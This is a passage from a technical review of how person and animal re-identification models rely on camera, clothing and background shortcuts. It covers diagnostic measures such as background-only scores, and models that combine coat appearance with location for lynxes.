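where $m_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of all embeddings from that camera, taken separately for each coordinate. This removes whatever the camera's images have in common. On unfamiliar data it improved every model tested, for example by 9.4% in mean average precision for one supervised model on Market-1501. (Mean average precision, or mAP, is a relative of MAP@R that covers the whole ranking.) On the data they were trained on, supervised models gained nothing. The method needs only camera labels, but it could also remove useful information if one camera mostly films a particular group of people, such as staff in uniform.

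The experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that camera bias comes from more than the image background, whereas *DART³* (2025) attributes it essentially to background. On photos labelled by body angle, normalising by angle alone raised mAP from 68.3% to 75.0%, almost as much as normalising by camera (76.2%), and using both gave 80.5%. Normalising by brightness or sharpness also helped. A fixed camera determines the light and the angle as well as the scene, so its effect on embeddings can't all be attributed to background.

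### Changed clothing

Clothes cause a similar problem, because a network trained on photos in which each person always wears the same coat can learn to identify people by their coats. *Causal Clothes-Invariant Feature Learning for Cloth-Changing Person Re-ID* (2023) applies causal intervention to this problem, treating clothing as DCML and CouCE treat background. The earlier objection to the adjustment formula also applies here if $X$ is the whole photo, since the photo includes the outfit. Clothing has one advantage over background in this respect, because some datasets show the same person in several outfits and so supply combinations of person and outfit that would otherwise be missing.

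Other methods use more direct information about clothes. According to *SCORE* (2026), some use clothing labels, some mask the clothes and require consistent results with and without them, and some add gait or body outlines. *SCORE* objects that this extra information is often unavailable in practice. Newer methods vary the colours and textures of clothes during training, much as BGAugment varies backgrounds. *SCORE* reports that these methods forget what they learned earlier when new datasets keep arriving.

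Removing one shortcut can leave others in place. *MSP-ReID* (2026) addresses hairstyle, which also stays the same across a person's photos until it suddenly changes. In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) criticise earlier work for focusing on differences between people without controlling the variation within each person. Their method contrasts hard examples and balances the two kinds of variation for each dataset, and they report the best results so far on four changed-clothing datasets. Contrasting hard examples has long been used in metric learning, so progress on this problem doesn't seem to depend on a causal formula.

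### Jaguars with and without their backgrounds

A jaguar's coat pattern is unique, so identifying it should not require the background. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, using photos by citizen scientists in the Brazilian Pantanal. Their benchmark has 1,895 training images of 31 jaguars and 371 test images, each with a mask from the segmentation model SAM 3.

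They score each model on two edited versions of the test set. One contains only the jaguar. In the other, an image generator replaces the jaguar with plausible vegetation, which avoids the jaguar-shaped hole that a plain cut-out would leave. The measure of reliance on context is the ratio

$$\text{BG/FG} = \frac{\text{mAP}}{\text{mAP (jaguar only)}}$$

where mAP is averaged over individuals, so that often-photographed jaguars don't dominate. A ratio above 1 means that the model identifies jaguars better from the vegetation than from the jaguar. The table shows some of the 16 models that the study tested without further training, followed by three fine-tuned ones (mAP in percent).

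| Model | Full photo | Jaguar only | Background only | BG/FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 (trained on wildlife) | 29.7 | 29.2 | 15.1 | 0.52 |
| MiewID-MSv3 (trained on wildlife) | 30.3 | 30.4 | 17.8 | 0.59 |
| DINOv3-ViT (general images) | 29.8 | 29.6 | 22.8 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNetV2-M (ImageNet) | 20.0 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 1.03 |
| meFeM-B (human faces) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| I-JEPA (ImageNet, no labels) | 23.8 | 23.8 | 27.8 | 1.17 |
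| MiewID-MSv2, fine-tuned with ArcFace | 45.8 | 47.2 | 14.8 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3-ViT, fine-tuned with ArcFace | 45.8 | 44.8 | 24.4 | 0.55 |
| MiewID-MSv3, fine-tuned in hyperbolic space | 59.8 | 63.7 | 10.5 | 0.17 |

Three of the 16 models have a ratio above 1. MiewID-MSv2 and EfficientNetV2-M have the same architecture, so the gap between their ratios, 0.52 and 1.03, comes from their training. DINOv3-ViT nearly matches the wildlife models on full photos but gets much more from the background.

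Fine-tuning lowers the ratio for the two ArcFace models only because it makes them much better at recognising the jaguar. The background score barely changes for MiewID-MSv2 (15.1% to 14.8%) and rises slightly for DINOv3-ViT. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues fine-tuned on cut-out jaguars without backgrounds, but they kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a new final part, so the ability to match backgrounds evidently survived from pretraining.

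The hyperbolic model, which places embeddings in a curved space and uses a contrastive loss, did lose some of this ability, and its score fell from 17.8% to 10.5%. A random ranking of the test images would score about 4%, so the model still gets some information from the background.

Two further cautions apply to these gains. The test set was sampled to include every individual, which suggests that the fine-tuned models were tested on jaguars they had trained on. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. A variant of the hyperbolic model scores 62.9% on full photos in the table of background results, but between 54.7% and 56.8% in the three runs listed elsewhere.

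The study's significance tests, which are stricter than its rankings, compare pairs of models that differ only in whether training penalizes the model for treating a photo and its mirror image as alike. A jaguar's left and right flanks have different patterns, so its mirror image doesn't match any real jaguar. After correction for multiple tests, no pair shows a significant difference in mAP on full photos or in how often the correct jaguar appears among the first one, five or ten results.

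Three of the five supported differences concern the mirror images. The other two come from two models trained with a triplet loss, whose background-only results differ on two of the three sets of generated vegetation. Across all triplet models, the mirror penalty raised the average BG/FG from 0.298 to 0.407, so correcting for one shortcut may strengthen another. The tests do not compare fine-tuned models with the originals, so they are not evidence for or against the large gains in the table.

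### Counterfactual retrieval in 34 datasets

Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, extended this kind of test to 34 datasets, from zebrafish to whales. They used SAM 3 to make masks for 457,238 images. They compared a sample of these with 400 hand-drawn masks and found a median overlap of 98.2%.

The study tests four versions of each image: the original, a foreground-only view, a shortcut-only view and a silhouette. The shortcut-only view keeps everything outside the mask and fills the animal with a uniform colour. The queries, database, labels and scoring stay the same throughout. The next table gives Recall@1, in percent, for DINOv3, a general model that the study did not train on these animals.

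| Dataset | Chance | Full image | Foreground only | Shortcut only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plains zebras | 3.0 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 3.2 |
| Sea turtles | 0.5 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| Leopards | 1.1 | 57.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Eurasian lynx | 1.9 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Saimaa ringed seals | 0.7 | 46.6 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| Brown bear heads | 1.6 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 72.4 |

When the leopards are removed from the images, the model still finds another photo of the right leopard 46.3% of the time, about 42 times the rate expected by chance. For seals, it does much better with the animal removed than with the animal alone. For zebras, its accuracy with the animal removed is at chance, probably in part because those images are cropped to the flank and contain little background.

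Upadhyay and colleagues summarise the results in two numbers. Let $R_{full}$, $R_{fg}$, $R_{sc}$ and $R_{rand}$ be Recall@1 for the full images, the foreground, the shortcut view and a random ranking. With negative differences set to zero,

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\min(R_{full}, R_{fg}) - R_{rand}}{1 - R_{rand}}, \qquad \text{SSI} = \min\left(1, \frac{R_{sc} - R_{rand}}{R_{full} - R_{rand}}\right)$$

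CFR is high only if retrieval works both on full images and on the animal alone. The shortcut signal indicator (SSI) is the share of the above-chance score that the model can recover without the animal's appearance. For species identified by their surface pattern, SSI uses the silhouette score instead if it is higher.

MegaDescriptor, a model trained on wildlife, scores 61.3% on the full lynx images, 50.2% on the animal alone and 50.3% on the shortcut view, which gives a CFR of 0.49 and an SSI of 0.82. A standard benchmark would report only the 61.3%. On zebrafish, both numbers are high, so either the fish or the surroundings can be enough to identify the individual.

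Models with similar accuracy can also differ in SSI. MegaDescriptor and MiewID both find the right humpback whale about 88% of the time, but MegaDescriptor's SSI is 0.32 and MiewID's is 0.81. MiewID may still be recognising the whale by a legitimate feature, because the shortcut view keeps a hole in the shape of the whale's tail, and biologists identify humpbacks partly by the tail's outline.

To test a remedy, Upadhyay and colleagues trained MegaDescriptor on 22 of the datasets after replacing a share of the images with cut-outs of the animals. They classed a dataset as shortcut-driven if it had a low CFR and a high SSI. Seven of the 34 datasets were shortcut-driven with ordinary training or with 25% cut-outs, four with 50% and three with 75%. SSI fell from high to low on one set of hyena images, even though that set was not used in training. But some datasets stopped being classed as shortcut-driven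 only because their SSI fell, while recognition of the animal stayed poor. For aerial images of cattle, CFR and SSI both stayed high whatever the share of cut-outs.

### What a background-only score measures

A background-only score shows that a model can identify an individual from the surroundings, but not that the surroundings determined any particular match. A model may match a zebrafish by its stripes without needing the tank behind it, yet still succeed when shown only the tank. Upadhyay and colleagues accept this limit. They call their protocol a diagnostic, not a causal explanation, and say that a high SSI does not prove failure.

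A low score doesn't prove that the background is harmless either. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary network found few people from the background alone, yet random backgrounds severely reduced its accuracy. To find out how much the background affects a ranking, researchers have to put the background and the object in conflict, as the swap test does. For a single match, they could replace the query's background and check whether the same image still comes first.

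The outline of a removed animal can also raise scores on background-only images. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues tested 102 models on images in which the jaguar was replaced either with generated vegetation or with a plain jaguar-shaped hole. Twelve models did at least as well without the jaguar as with it when the hole was left plain, but only three did when vegetation filled it. The shortcut-only view in the 34 datasets has such a hole, so its scores probably overstate how much the models get from scenery. Generated vegetation is only a partial solution, because the size and position of the filled area may still hint at the animal's pose.

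A background-only score also doesn't distinguish between matching the scene of a single sighting and matching a jaguar's usual territory. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing cut-out jaguars, so two photos from the same sighting could both remain if the jaguar had moved. A model could then match the photos by their shared riverbank, which would be useless the next year. Matching the jaguar's usual territory could work for longer.

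### Using the background on purpose

All of these studies treat background as a problem. Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024), in *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, object that methods such as training with random backgrounds assume the background should be uninformative. If two lynxes look alike and one of them lives 80 kilometres away, the place is good evidence. They propose to model the two sources separately and then combine them:

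$$p(k \mid \text{image}) \propto \Phi_k(x_{FG})\,\Psi_k(x_{BG}, x_\theta)$$

Here $\Phi_k$ measures how well the animal's appearance $x_{FG}$ fits individual $k$, and $\Psi_k$ is the probability of meeting that individual at this place or time. $\Psi_k$ can depend on the background $x_{BG}$ or on records $x_\theta$ such as GPS position and date. For lynxes, $\Psi_k$ falls with the distance from the individual's usual or last known location.

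Suppose the coat gives lynx A a probability of 0.6 and lynx B 0.4, but the location gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.12 for A and 0.32 for B, so B is the more likely match, at 73%. If the coat gave A 0.95 and B 0.05, A would be the more likely match, at 83%, despite the location. This calculation only works if the network's probabilities are realistic, and neural networks tend to be overconfident. Picek and colleagues therefore train their network to be less certain about individuals with few training photos, a step known as calibration.

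The experiment used 6,743 camera-trap images of 103 lynxes, with photos from before 2020 for training and later ones for testing. The last column shows accuracy on photos taken at places where the training data has no photos of that lynx.

| What the model uses | Accuracy overall (%) | Accuracy at new places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 49.7 | 13.9 |
| Background only | 27.1 | 3.5 |
| Lynx only | 49.3 | 16.3 |
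| Lynx only, calibrated | 52.5 | 19.1 |
| Calibrated, with location inferred from the background | 57.1 | 17.2 |
| Calibrated, with location from GPS | 60.9 | 19.6 |

The best version makes 22.3% fewer errors than the whole-image model. On photos of sea turtles, accuracy rose from the 17.1% published earlier to 25.7%, or 10.4% fewer errors (the paper's abstract gives 8.8%). Picek and colleagues' results show that accuracy at new places rose from 13.9% to 19.6%, or about 41%, although they say it almost doubled.

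Nearly all of the improvement at new places comes from removing the background and calibrating the network. Adding the location inferred from the background then lowers accuracy there from 19.1% to 17.2%, as expected when an animal has left its usual area. For the turtles, the method doesn't use background pixels. Removing the background raised accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%, and the later gain came mostly from the dates of the photos. The results therefore support using knowledge of place and time more than using the pixels behind the animal.

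Picek and colleagues also show why the two sources should be kept separate. Without calibration, adding the GPS-based location to the whole-image model reduced accuracy from 49.7% to 42.3%, while adding it to the lynx-only model raised accuracy from 49.3% to 57.1%. The whole-image model already used the scenery, so the location probably counted twice. In another experiment, they wrote the name of the camera location onto each cut-out image. Overall accuracy rose to 52.1%, but accuracy at new places dropped to 11.0% because the network learned to rely on the text.

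Using the background deliberately therefore still requires an appearance model that ignores it, which DCML, CouCE and BGAugment try to provide. Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position on person re-identification in *Background Matters Too*. They argue that background information is as important as information about the person, but their method models the background to suppress it. It penalises similarity between foreground and background features, much as CouCE does with its estimated background vector.

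A ranger who wants the most likely identity of a lynx should add the location back, but a biologist who studies how lynxes move should not, because it would bias the model towards identifications in which the animals stay where they were. Separate scores for location and coat pattern let the biologist leave the location out, which is impossible if a single embedding mixes the two.

The method by Picek and colleagues has not been shown to work for retrieval of unseen individuals. It chooses among known lynxes, each with a usual location from the training data, and a newly arrived lynx has no such location. A retrieval system could instead store the place and date of every database photo and combine them with coat similarity. It would need an estimate of how far lynxes generally travel, which it could learn from other individuals.
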